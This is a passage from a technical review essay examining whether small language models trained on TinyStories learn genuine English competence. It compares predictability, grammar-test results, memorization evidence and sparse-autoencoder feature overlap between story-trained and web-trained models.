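The adult stories are closer to TinyStories than to the web, despite having about the same readability as FineWeb-Edu, which fits Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick's point about the prompt template. (Whether this simplicity is what makes small models fluent is a separate question, for the next section.)

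### Why compression shows a smaller gap

The difference in predictability almost disappears when measured with gzip. *CurLL* (2025) describes a synthetic corpus for children aged ten and under. Gzip shrinks it to between 31% and 36% of its original size, compared with 38% for English Wikipedia. *CurLL* concludes from this that its corpus is about as linguistically varied as large-scale web text.

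That conclusion seems too strong. Gzip searches for earlier copies of a string only in the last 32 kilobytes, or about 35 stories of TinyStories length. It can't build up statistics over a million stories as a language model does, and it can't use the structure two sentences share if their words differ. It therefore measures local, literal repetition and misses most of what makes stories easy to predict.

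Length also distorts compression ratios. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports a ratio of 2.62 for 500 news articles, 2.37 for the first three sentences of each, and 2.28 for human summaries of them. Journalists wrote all three, so the longer texts aren't meaningfully more formulaic. The paper warns that conclusions about diversity are unreliable unless they account for length.

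*The Statistical Signature of LLMs* compares only documents of similar length and finds that text from language models compresses better than human text. The models' text also becomes more compressible as it gets longer, while human text stays about the same. Some of the regularity of TinyStories therefore probably comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which wrote it, and would remain if they had written for adults.

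### Matching a transformer with counts

Nguyen's comparison of transformers with counting rules is a more direct test. It works as follows:

1. Take up to seven of the tokens just before the one to predict.
2. Keep each token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any single token.
3. Find every place in the training text that fits the resulting pattern, and count which tokens come next. A token's share of these counts is its probability under the rule.
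4. Do the same for every combination of kept, dropped and replaced tokens.
5. Pick the rule whose probabilities are closest to the transformer's, and check whether both have the same top choice.

In symbols, the rule for a given pattern assigns token t the probability

R(t) = (number of times the pattern is followed by t) / (number of times the pattern is followed by any token)

Suppose the context is "the tired dog". If the rule keeps all three tokens, it uses only what followed "the tired dog" in training. If it drops "tired", it uses what followed "the dog". With a wildcard in place of "tired", it also counts what followed "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". In one test story about a rhinoceros, the context was "Roxy loved to". The transformer's top choice was "play", and so was that of the closest rule, which looked for a full stop, any token, and then "loved to". (The story actually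 continued with "climb".)

This table gives the percentage of tokens on which the transformer and the rules agreed.

| Rules allowed, with up to seven tokens of context | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, drop or wildcard, best rule each time | 78.9 | 67.7 |
| Keep or drop, best rule each time | 71.2 | 59.0 |
| Most recent tokens only, best length each time | 65.2 | 52.7 |
| Backoff, one fixed procedure | 56.7 | 43.9 |

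The top row is less impressive than it looks, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction. With seven tokens of context there are 378 distinct rules, according to the paper, though its counts for shorter contexts (2, 5, 13, 34, 89, 233) would continue with 610. With so many candidates, some will agree with the transformer by luck. In a Wikipedia passage about a bird whose front toes "are partially joined at the base", the rule that best matched the transformer's prediction for the second "the" kept an earlier "the", "are" and "joined" but replaced "at" with a wildcard, even though "at" is surely the best clue that "the" comes next.

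Nguyen calls the rules descriptive, not explanatory, because an explanation would have to predict in advance which rule applies. Nguyen also points out that a trivial set of rules, with one for each word in the vocabulary that always predicts that word, would match every top choice. Nguyen therefore measured the distance between the rules' full probability distributions and the transformer's, on a scale from 0 to 1. On TinyStories, the average distance for the closest rule fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven. The rules do capture something real about the predictions, but the 79% figure doesn't measure how much of the transformer's computation is counting.

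Backoff avoids the problem because its choice of rule doesn't depend on the transformer's predictions. It always uses the longest run of recent tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training text. It agrees with the transformer on 57% of tokens in stories and 44% on Wikipedia. The gap between the two corpora is 13 points with backoff and 11 points in the top row, so choosing rules in hindsight inflates agreement on both corpora but doesn't create the gap.

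Longer context also helps backoff more on stories than on Wikipedia. With three tokens of context, it scores 49% on stories and 43% on Wikipedia. Another four tokens add eight points on stories but only one on Wikipedia, probably because a run of five or more tokens from an encyclopedia article has usually occurred too few times to give useful counts.

The Wikipedia transformer in this table is also much larger than the TinyStories one, but Nguyen trained both sizes on both corpora for a single pass. At 160 million parameters, the best rule matched 79.6% of top choices on TinyStories and 67.8% on Wikipedia. At 1.4 billion, the figures were 79.3% and 67.7%. Size made almost no difference, so the 12-point gap between the corpora comes from the data.

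### The loss on stories and on Wikipedia

The same single-pass runs provide the best comparison of losses, because every model used the same tokenizer.

| Parameters | Loss on stories | Loss on Wikipedia | Top choice correct, stories | Top choice correct, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 1.43 | 2.63 | 63.2% | 50.0% |
| 420 million | 1.28 | 2.43 | 65.9% | 52.3% |
| 1.4 billion | 1.22 | 2.26 | 66.9% | 54.9% |

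For models of equal size, the loss per token is 1.04 to 1.20 nats higher on Wikipedia than on stories. Perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely next tokens, is about 4 on stories and 14 on Wikipedia for the smallest model, and 3.4 and 9.6 for the largest.

These runs also quantify the problem of changing size and data together. The loss is 0.83 nats higher for the large Wikipedia model than for the small story-trained model. The change of data adds 1.20 nats and the larger size subtracts 0.37, so someone comparing only those two models would underestimate the effect of the data by almost a third.

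Both columns show model losses, not the true entropy of the text. Training on four passes over the stories instead of one lowered the loss at 160 million parameters to about 1.11. The Wikipedia loss was still falling as the models grew, and faster than the story loss, so even larger models would probably narrow the gap further. The Wikipedia models also trained on more data, which should have helped them: one pass over Wikipedia is 4.4 billion tokens, nine times as many as one pass over TinyStories. The second decimal place doesn't mean much because the test sets were small, with 100 stories and ten 2,048-token stretches of Wikipedia.

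Even with a shared tokenizer, web text uses more tokens per word than story text, because rare words break into more pieces. In Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick's data, a word averages 1.22 tokens in TinyStories and 1.29 in FineWeb-Edu. The gap in predictability is therefore slightly larger per word than per token.

Wikipedia also doesn't represent the web as a whole. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick used three mid-sized web-trained models to score all their corpora, including web pages from FineWeb-Edu. The average perplexity was 3.9 on TinyStories, 5.2 on their own children's stories, 5.5 on the adult stories and 9.3 on FineWeb-Edu. The gap between TinyStories and FineWeb-Edu is roughly 0.9 nats, close to Nguyen's figure although the models, tokenizers and texts were all different. The models may have seen some of the FineWeb-Edu pages during training, which would make the web look more predictable than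 it is.

### A difference of degree

A gap of about one nat per token means that the probability a model gives to the true next token is, on a geometric average, nearly three times as high in stories as on the web. But TinyStories lies at the easy end of a range that includes ordinary human writing, and these measurements give no sign of a sharp break between the two kinds of text. *Linguistic Collapse* found that token frequencies in TinyStories are distributed similarly to those in real human language, and in Finke and colleagues' data, the frequencies of longer phrases approximately follow the power law typical of large natural corpora.

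*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) used large web-trained models to measure how predictable several genres are. Fiction posted on Reddit came to 2.56 nats per token, about the same as Nguyen's losses on Wikipedia, though with a different tokenizer. So stories as such aren't especially predictable. Children's stories were more predictable, whether people or language models wrote them, and modern poetry was the least predictable.

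Zhong and colleagues also had a language model split each text into coherent chunks, then split those chunks, and so on down to single tokens. They compared the chunk sizes with those produced by random splitting, and looked for the limit on chunks per split that gave the closest match. The best limit was two for TinyStories, three for human-written children's stories, four for the Reddit fiction and six for poetry. This is weak evidence that machine authorship makes stories simpler than writing for children alone would. With one of the two language models they used, a limit of three or four fitted TinyStories nearly as well as two.

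Longer context also improves prediction in a similar way in both kinds of text. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated that the gap between H(n) and its floor shrinks roughly as a power of n, with an exponent of 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. If those curves hold over the whole range, ten times as much context leaves 47% of that gap in a story and 54% in a Wikipedia article.

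## Does fluency in simple stories show competence in language?

Since stories are about one nat per token easier to predict than Wikipedia, a small model might write them fluently just because they are easy. Whether its fluency still shows competence in English depends on the standard, and there are at least four sensible ones:

1. Coherence in-distribution. Given an opening like those in its training text, the model writes a continuation that makes sense.
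2. Recombination. The continuation is new, and not a training story with a few details changed.
3. Grammatical judgement. Of two sentences that differ in one point of grammar, the model gives the correct one a higher probability.
4. Robustness. The model still writes coherently when the opening comes from an unfamiliar kind of text.

Story-trained models do very well on coherence and probably well on recombination. Their grammatical judgement is patchy, and they are not robust.

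### Stories for children and for adults

The best evidence on coherence comes from Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick, who distinguish two meanings of "simple". A text can be readable, meaning easy for a human to understand, or statistically simple, meaning repetitive and predictable. TinyStories is both, so the success of small models trained on it doesn't show which of the two matters.

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to generate two corpora from matched prompts. LlamaTales-Jr is a replica of TinyStories, and its prompt has the same slots for three words and some plot features. The prompt for LlamaTales-GRE keeps these slots but takes the words from vocabulary lists for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools, and instructs the model to write as a renowned author for college graduates. They also made history, sports and news versions,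 and took samples of web text for comparison, mainly from FineWeb-Edu. Each corpus has about a billion tokens.

The adult stories are harder to read. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates an American school grade from sentence and word length, gives 9.6 for LlamaTales-GRE and 2.2 for LlamaTales-Jr. But the adult stories are still formulaic. Two of the samples in the appendix begin in a "mystical realm" where "the skies raged with perpetual" storms in one and twilight in the other.

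Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick then trained models of six sizes on each main corpus, ranging from one layer and 262,000 parameters to eight layers and 33 million, not counting embeddings. Every model made ten passes over its corpus, or about 10 billion tokens. Each then continued 1,000 openings of 50 tokens from documents it had not seen, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rated the coherence of the continuations from 1 to 100.

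The same judge also rated the training texts, which allowed Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick to define a learnability ratio:

learnability = coherence of the model's output ÷ coherence of its training text

Dividing the coherence score of a model's output by that of its training text is meant to make the comparison fair, because a model shouldn't be expected to write more coherently than the text it learned from. For example, the training text of LlamaTales-GRE has a coherence of 94.4. After one pass over it, a model's output already scored above 85, a ratio of at least 0.90 (85 ÷ 94.4). FineWeb-Edu scores only 77.4, so a model trained on it would need an output score of about 70 for the same ratio.

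| Corpus | School grade | Coherence of the corpus | Learnability ratio of small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 2.4 | 90.1 | close to 1 |
| LlamaTales-Jr | 2.2 | 89.5 | close to 1 |
| LlamaTales-GRE | 9.6 | 94.4 | close to 1 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 10.7 | 77.4 | clearly lower |

Small models learned the adult stories as well as the children's stories. They learned web text much less well, although it is about as hard to read as the adult stories. So childlike language isn't necessary for a small model to be coherent.

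Simpler text doesn't seem to speed up learning either. Models trained on TinyStories or LlamaTales-Jr scored lower after the first pass than models trained on the adult stories in LlamaTales-GRE, and caught up over later passes. I would not put much weight on that early lead, though.

The adult stories were more coherent, which raises the score a model can reach. They were also nearly three times as long as those in TinyStories, at about 500 tokens each.

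### Did repetition make the difference?

If readability doesn't explain the success of small models, statistical simplicity might. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick plotted the learnability ratio against the number of distinct three-token runs in each corpus. The synthetic corpora had few distinct runs and ratios near 1, while the web corpora had many and lower ratios. In their slides, they reasonably present n-gram diversity as a possible explanation and the result as a correlation.

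The web corpora differ from the synthetic ones in n-gram diversity, but also in who wrote them, their range of topics and genres, and the amount of debris, such as menus and broken lists. The points in the plot form two clusters, and any property that separates the clusters would produce the same correlation. Within the synthetic cluster, diversity doesn't seem to predict much. LlamaTales-GRE has nearly twice as many distinct four-token runs as TinyStories, and small models learned it at least as well, though ratios that are all close to 1 leave little room for a difference. A cleaner experiment would have one model write stories from ten prompt templates, then a hundred, then a thousand, with everything else fixed.

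Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, came closer to isolating simplicity by holding the content fixed. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite 2 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, one paragraph at a time, in shorter sentences and more common words, which reduced the number of distinct words from 5.2 million to 2.8 million. They then trained models of 28 to 500 million parameters on either the original or the simplified text. As the models got smaller, perplexity rose much less on the simplified text than on the original, so some kind of simplicity helps small models even when the range of topics stays the same.

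But the rewriting made the text both more readable and more predictable, and it replaced human sentences with machine-written ones, so the results don't show which of these changes helped. Without further training on the tasks, models trained on the simplified text beat those trained on the originals on tests of linguistic knowledge, but did worse on tests of world knowledge and of keeping track of entities in a passage.

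Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick also did not try mixed corpora, which they suggest might make small models less brittle. *Regional Tiny Stories* mentions an experiment in which adding other synthetic text to a subset of TinyStories brought little or no improvement. That experiment compared two different architectures, so it is weak evidence about the effect of mixing.

### How far to trust the judge

All the coherence scores come from one language model, and the evidence that it judges well is stronger for readability than for coherence. Its readability ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with teachers' ratings of about 5,000 passages, compared with 0.49 for Flesch–Kincaid. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick had no human ratings of coherence, so they checked that the scores agreed with their own ranking of 14 web-trained models, from Pythia-70M at the bottom to Llama-3.1-70B at the top. This is good evidence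 that the judge can distinguish a very weak model from a very strong one, but it doesn't show that a difference between scores of 88 and 92 is meaningful.

A Llama judge might also favour stories written by another Llama model. OpenAI's models wrote TinyStories and Llama wrote its replica, so comparing their scores gives a rough check. The judge gave TinyStories 90.1 and the replica 89.5, so it showed no sign of favouring its own family.

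A more serious concern is how the judge's instructions define coherence. They describe coherent text as building from sentence to sentence, which a short polished story does but a web page often doesn't. Dolma, a corpus of mostly human text, scored only 60.2 for coherence. The judge also rated each text separately, so its scores couldn't reflect repetition across texts, such as a thousand stories with the same plot.

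The large effects are still credible despite these doubts. Small models write stories much better than they write web pages, and a moderately biased judge would still have detected that difference. The claim that a 33-million-parameter model matches Llama-3.1-70B on adult stories is less secure, since it depends on two high scores being nearly equal. It also covers only short continuations of one kind of story.

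### Copying and recombining

A model that copied its training stories would score highly on coherence without any competence in language. To address this objection, Eldan and Li distinguished three levels of memorization. In exact memorization, the model reproduces a training story or a large part of one. In simple template matching, it changes the names or the setting and keeps the rest. In complex template matching, it keeps only the outline of the plot and fills in new details.

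To test for the simpler kinds, they cut 100 training stories after about 40% of their length and had the models write new endings. They then measured how many of the word runs in a new ending also occurred in another text:

overlap(A, B) = (number of k-word runs in A that also occur in B) ÷ (number of k-word runs in A)

The overlap between "the dog ran home" and "the dog ran away" is 0.67, because two of the three two-word runs in the first also occur in the second. Most of the new endings had little overlap with the original endings, even though the models had been trained on the originals. They also weren't close to any other training story, and most of their runs of four or five words didn't occur anywhere in the training data. This is strong evidence against exact memorization and simple template matching.

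The paper's example shows why the third level is harder to rule out. In the story's opening, Tim keeps pointing a noisy toy laser at Jen's doll and won't stop when she tells him to. A model with 28 million parameters wrote a new ending, and Eldan and Li searched the corpus for the story with the highest overlap. In that story, which had an overlap of only 0.29, Tom keeps blowing a noisy horn while Lila combs her doll, and won't stop when she tells him to. So the corpus contains the same situation at least twice with almost no shared wording. A model could follow such an outline without any measure of word overlap detecting it.

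Eldan and Li add that the training stories may already cover nearly every plot of this kind. If so, even an inventive writer would appear to be matching templates.

The researchers also tested whether a model could follow a combination of instructions it hadn't seen in training. They removed every example from TinyStories-Instruct that specified both a summary and a list of words, then gave a 33-million-parameter model both at once. In the one published example, the words are "come", "road" and "sad", and the summary describes a bus that envies a shiny new car, has an operation to go faster, and befriends the car. The story uses all three words and ends in friendship, but it leaves out the operation. This is a respectable attempt, but one example doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Only the combination was new, since the model had been trained on each kind of instruction separately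 with the same sort of story.

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick later repeated the novelty test on their own models and found many sequences of three to five tokens that were absent from the training data. They concluded that the models recombine patterns and don't merely memorize. But novelty counts in a model's favor only if the text is coherent, since a random string of words would be almost entirely novel. Their small models trained on FineWeb-Edu produced more new sequences than the story-trained models, but their writing was worse.

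Web-trained models also reuse text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill et al., 2024) found that output from the Pythia models contains fewer new runs of more than four tokens than human writing does, and that larger models produce less novel text than smaller ones. Reusing phrases is therefore not peculiar to tiny models trained on narrow data, and it doesn't by itself count against them.

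### Tests of grammar

Grammar tests don't need a judge, and they avoid the problem of copying. The most common one for these models is BLiMP, which consists of 67 sets of sentence pairs. Each pair has one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence that differ as little as possible, and a model is right if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). A typical pair is "the pilot smiles" and "the pilot smile". Guessing gives a score of 0.50.

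Paraskeva, van Duijn and colleagues (2025), in *Data Efficient Pre-training for Language Models*, used BLiMP to compare models trained on TinyStories with models trained on the BabyLM corpus, about 100 million words of human-produced text including speech to children, other dialogue, books and Wikipedia. They trained models of 17, 58 and 91 million parameters on up to 160 million tokens of each corpus, with three runs per setting. At 160 million tokens, the TinyStories models scored 0.61 to 0.63 and the BabyLM models 0.71 to 0.73. The model sizes and token counts match, so the difference of about ten points comes from the data or the tokenizers, which had 8,000 entries for TinyStories and 16,000 for BabyLM.

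The scores of story-trained models levelled off at around 64 million training tokens, and even the full corpus brought no significant improvement. For the 91-million-parameter models, the results on individual tests are more revealing than the average.

| Test | TinyStories | BabyLM |
|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Irregular past participles of verbs | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Determiner and noun ("this dog", not "these dog") | 0.80 | 0.98 |
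| Regular subject and verb | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Subject and verb with a distracting noun between them | 0.40 | 0.69 |

Story-trained models do slightly better on irregular participles, which occur very often in stories, but much worse on subject-verb agreement. The last row covers sentences like "the farmer next to the guards arrives", where the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject. A score of 0.40 is below chance, so the model picks the wrong sentence more often than the right one. The most likely explanation is that it often makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, a shortcut that works in most short sentences.

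This seems to conflict with the high marks for grammar that GPT-4 gave to story-trained models, but both results can be correct. A model writing its own story will mostly use constructions that were common in its training data, while BLiMP tests it on constructions chosen in advance. Together, the results suggest that the models have mastered the grammar of TinyStories but not the grammar of English.

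Vocabulary may account for some of the gap. BLiMP contains many words rare or absent in TinyStories, and a model can't be expected to distinguish singular from plural forms of unfamiliar nouns. A version of BLiMP limited to words common in TinyStories would show how much of the gap is due to vocabulary.

Paraskeva and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection that includes recognizing sentiment and paraphrases. The gap nearly disappeared. The 91-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories averaged 0.691, and the one trained on BabyLM averaged 0.698. They see this as a sign that narrative data can teach useful aspects of language, but the evidence is fairly weak because both models scored close to chance on some tasks, including 0.35 and 0.34 on one with three possible answers. Fine-tuning also trains every model further on the task, which can hide differences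 in what the models had learned before.

### Web text in simple words

Another way to find out what stories lack is to simplify the vocabulary of web text while keeping its variety. Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, filtered a large web-based corpus with a list of 21,036 words from transcripts of speech to children. They kept only passages in which at most 1.5% of the words were missing from the list. About half of the filtered text came from books.

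Their main finding is that a model with 165 million parameters, trained on 22 billion tokens of this text, beat the web-trained Pythia 1B on eight tasks filtered in the same way, by an average of 0.64 to 0.62. That lead depends on one task, RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The small model scored 0.79 on RTE and Pythia 0.50. Without RTE, the averages are 0.62 for the small model and 0.63 for Pythia. The filtered RTE scores of all eight models compared are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the filter left very few questions, perhaps only 14. Pythia also did better on the filtered BLiMP, by 0.83 to 0.76.

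Comparing models of equal size is more useful. Muckatira and colleagues trained pairs of models on 2.1 billion tokens of either filtered or ordinary web text. The models in the largest pair had 165 million parameters each. These are their BLiMP scores, averaged over twelve grammatical phenomena.

| Training text | BLiMP, simple words only | Full BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text | 0.794 | 0.774 |
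| Ordinary web text | 0.768 | 0.771 |

On the full test, the two models had almost the same average score. The model trained on ordinary text did better on eight of the twelve phenomena, including subject–verb agreement (0.830 against 0.786), but the other model made up the difference, mostly on quantifiers such as "every" and "few".

Still, restricting the vocabulary barely lowered scores overall, whereas Paraskeva and colleagues' models scored about ten points lower when trained on TinyStories than when trained on BabyLM. The main problem with stories is therefore more likely to be their narrow range of sentence structures than their simple words. However, the restricted vocabulary still had 21,036 words, which is far less restrictive than the list behind TinyStories.

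### Speech to children as training data

Research on child-directed speech supports the same conclusion. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models on 29 million words from each of five sources. GPT-2 predicts the next token, while RoBERTa fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The sources included CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children, and TinyDialogues, a set of conversations that GPT-4 wrote for children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15. They tested the models on Zorro, a set of minimal pairs like BLiMP's but with words that suit child-directed language.

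| Training text | Zorro, GPT-2 | Zorro, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 78.3% | 58.4% |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 60.8% |
| Film and TV subtitles | 81.0% | 62.6% |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 59.4% |

GPT-2 did best when trained on the most varied source, and the other differences were small. Real speech to children had no advantage over Wikipedia, and presenting the conversations in order of the child's age didn't help. RoBERTa did best when trained on the synthetic conversations, by 16 points. Because the ranking of corpora changes this much with the architecture, it is a poor basis for general claims about which text is best for learning grammar.

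The table shows that machine-written text for children can teach grammar reasonably well. GPT-2 scores only 4.4 points lower on Zorro when trained on TinyDialogues than when trained on the BabyLM mixture, whereas TinyStories trailed by ten points on BLiMP. The gap may be smaller partly because Zorro uses easier vocabulary and partly because TinyDialogues is more varied and includes conversations with teenagers.

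The choice of test can reverse a result. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-2 models trained on CHILDES with ones trained on an equal amount of Wikipedia text. Both scored 0.61 on BLiMP. On Zorro, CHILDES training scored 0.76 and Wikipedia training 0.69, but on CLAMS, a test of subject–verb agreement, CHILDES training scored 0.60 and Wikipedia training 0.71. The advantage on Zorro came partly from questions, which make up 40% of the English CHILDES data.

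Word frequency is another confound. "Daddy" occurs 7,028 times in Padovani and colleagues' CHILDES sample and five times in their Wikipedia sample, so a test sentence containing the word favours the CHILDES-trained model regardless of grammar. They built two new sets of sentence pairs, one from each corpus's vocabulary, using both common and rare words. With frequency controlled, training on CHILDES still didn't produce better generalization.

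Later work has found little special about language for children. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models learned the meanings of verbs after information about syntax or which words occur together was removed from the training text. Models trained on speech to children coped better than those trained on writing, but so did models trained on speech between adults. For Romanian, *BLiMP-RO* (2026) compares captions from children's programmes with other training data and concludes that books are better for learning grammar.

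### Is narrowness peculiar to story-trained models?

Story-trained models do worst on robustness. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick found that their coherence dropped when they continued openings from other corpora. The most striking drop was in models trained on LlamaTales-GRE and given openings from LlamaTales-Jr. The same Llama model generated both corpora with the same slots for words and plot features, so only the intended readers and the vocabulary differed. A person who could write a sophisticated fantasy story would have no trouble continuing a simple one about a rabbit.

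A defender of small models can reply that every language model depends on its training distribution, and there is good evidence for this. Merrill and Elazar found that Pythia models predict a sequence of tokens better when it appeared more often in their training data. Muckatira and colleagues found that their 165-million-parameter model trained on ordinary web text had a perplexity of 29.0 on such text and 33.9 on the filtered version, even though the filtered version uses simpler words. The model trained on filtered text reached 20.6 on that version, which is half a nat per token better. When Eldan and Li gave GPT2-XL the opening of a story about a sad talking pumpkin, its continuation turned into what reads like a post-match interview with an athlete.

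The reply is correct that narrowness is a matter of degree, but TinyStories is far narrower than the web. Almost any text a user might type resembles something on the web, and very little of it resembles anything in TinyStories. Llama-3.1-70B did well on openings from LlamaTales-GRE without training on that corpus, whereas small models trained on a sister corpus did not do well on them.

Llama is also vastly larger, so this contrast mixes the size gap with the data gap. Small models trained on web text also struggle, even with ordinary prompts. A model with 33 million parameters seems able to write either one kind of text well or many kinds badly, so we shouldn't attribute the lack of general competence to the narrow corpus alone. Testing a large model trained only on stories with the same unfamiliar openings would help to separate the two causes.

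For research on the internals of these models, the failures on grammar matter more than the success on stories. Suppose researchers find a circuit in a story-trained model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuit might find the subject or just the nearest noun, and in most training sentences both methods would produce the same verb. Sentences like the one about the farmer and the guards distinguish the two methods, and only a circuit that gets such sentences right is a plausible model of how a more competent system handles agreement.

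## Do story-trained and web-trained models learn the same features?

A circuit connects features, so it helps to ask whether two models share features before asking whether they share circuits. Researchers know almost nothing about whether story-trained and web-trained models learn the same features, because there seems to be no published study that matches the features of one with those of the other. The best substitutes are comparisons between models that differ less, and even there a large share of the features often has no counterpart. Methods for finding features do seem to work on both kinds of model, at least in the few cases where researchers have tried the same method on both, but this doesn't show that the features are the same.

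### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons are a poor guide to what a model represents, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more features than neurons and therefore spreads each feature over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to separate them again. Researchers record the activations at one layer of a finished language model while it processes text, and train the SAE to rewrite them:

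z = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = D z + c

Here x is the list of activations for one token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is the direction that this feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimizes

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ zᵢ

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum penalizes every active feature, so only a few are active on any one token. GPT2-small's activations at each layer are lists of 768 numbers. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 46,080 features on these activations, and one of their standard SAEs averaged about 69 active features per token. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K strongest features.

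Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages where it is most active, or by having a language model describe those passages and testing the description on new text. A plausible description is weak evidence, because SAEs trained on transformers with random weights also produce interpretable features, as Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. Most of these features are simple and respond to a single token.

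### How to compare two sets of features

If two SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same model, their features are directions in the same space, so researchers can compare them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The features have no natural order, so an algorithm pairs each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other to maximize the average similarity. A common rule counts a pair as shared if its similarity is at least 0.7.

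Two models have different coordinates, as McCann's seeds did, and often different widths, so their directions aren't comparable. Lan and colleagues instead run the same text through both models and match each feature in one to the feature in the other whose activity correlates with it most strongly across tokens. This only works if both models use the same tokenizer.

Lan and colleagues also test whether the paired features are arranged similarly in both models, for example whether features for related emotions lie close together in each. Their main measure, SVCCA, finds the combinations of coordinates in the two models that correlate most strongly and averages those correlations. A score of 1 means perfect correlation, and random pairs score close to 0.

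### How much do two SAEs on one model differ?

Any claim that two models share features needs a baseline, and the obvious one is how well two SAEs agree when they differ only in random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two such SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order, and only 42% of the features were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

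| Language model | Features in the SAE | Agreement between SAE seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% of features shared |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% of features shared |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | a feature reappears in about 75% of other runs |
| One-layer story-trained model (21M) | 16,384 | average cosine similarity of 0.9 |

The GPT-2 figure comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer. It is higher than the Pythia figure, probably in part because the dictionary is half the size. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement falls as the number of features grows. Their definition was stricter, requiring the weights that detect a feature to match as well as its direction.

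The story-trained model that Lan and colleagues tested seems to have the most reproducible features, but it isn't clear that the simple training text is the reason. The model has only one layer, and its SAEs used the older design with a penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more stable than TopK. Braun and colleagues also found that standard SAEs with a penalty learn similar features across seeds on GPT2-small.

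The features that don't recur across runs matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of the stable features, which recur in at least 95% of runs, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones, which recur in at most 5%. Removing the stable features did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. The unstable features are active less often and tend to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. They also lie in much the same region of the space in every run, so SAEs with different seeds seem to divide that region differently.

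Comparisons across models should be judged against this baseline. Finding partners in a web-trained model for 35% of a story-trained model's features would be a poor result if two runs on one model agreed completely, but quite a good one if they agreed on only 42%.

### Features in web-trained models of different sizes

Lan and colleagues compared several pairs of web-trained models, including Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. Layer 11 of the smaller Gemma model and layer 21 of the larger had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features within each model, gave 0.195, compared with less than 0.001 for random pairs. Middle layers matched best, and the first layer did not match at all.

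They also compared groups of features, each for one kind of concept. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83 and 228 features for time scored 0.59. Random pairings within the same groups scored 0.15 and 0.05. Features for countries matched well in the Pythia pair but not convincingly between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B.

These scores describe only a minority of the features. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that respond mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no common word among their five most activating tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. Usually 10% to 30% of the pairs remained. The results therefore support a shared core of similarly arranged features, but provide little evidence about the rest.

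The size gap in these comparisons is also modest. The larger Pythia model has 2.3 times as many parameters as the smaller one, and both were trained on the same corpus, the Pile. The comparison therefore covers only a small part of the size difference between tiny and web-scale models, and none of the difference in their training data.

Some studies vary the training data, but only for the SAE. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trains one set of SAEs on text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent whole texts) of machine-learning papers and another on embeddings of astrophysics papers. Only a small minority of the features aligned. Lan and colleagues also compared two sets of SAEs on Pythia-70M, one trained on the Pile and the other on the RedPajama corpus. They found almost no similarity at two of the layers, even though the language model was identical.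 One set had about 80 times as much training text as the other, so the kind of text may not be the only reason. Still, if one SAE is trained on stories and another on web pages, their features may differ even if the language models' features don't.

### What TinyStories leaves in the weights

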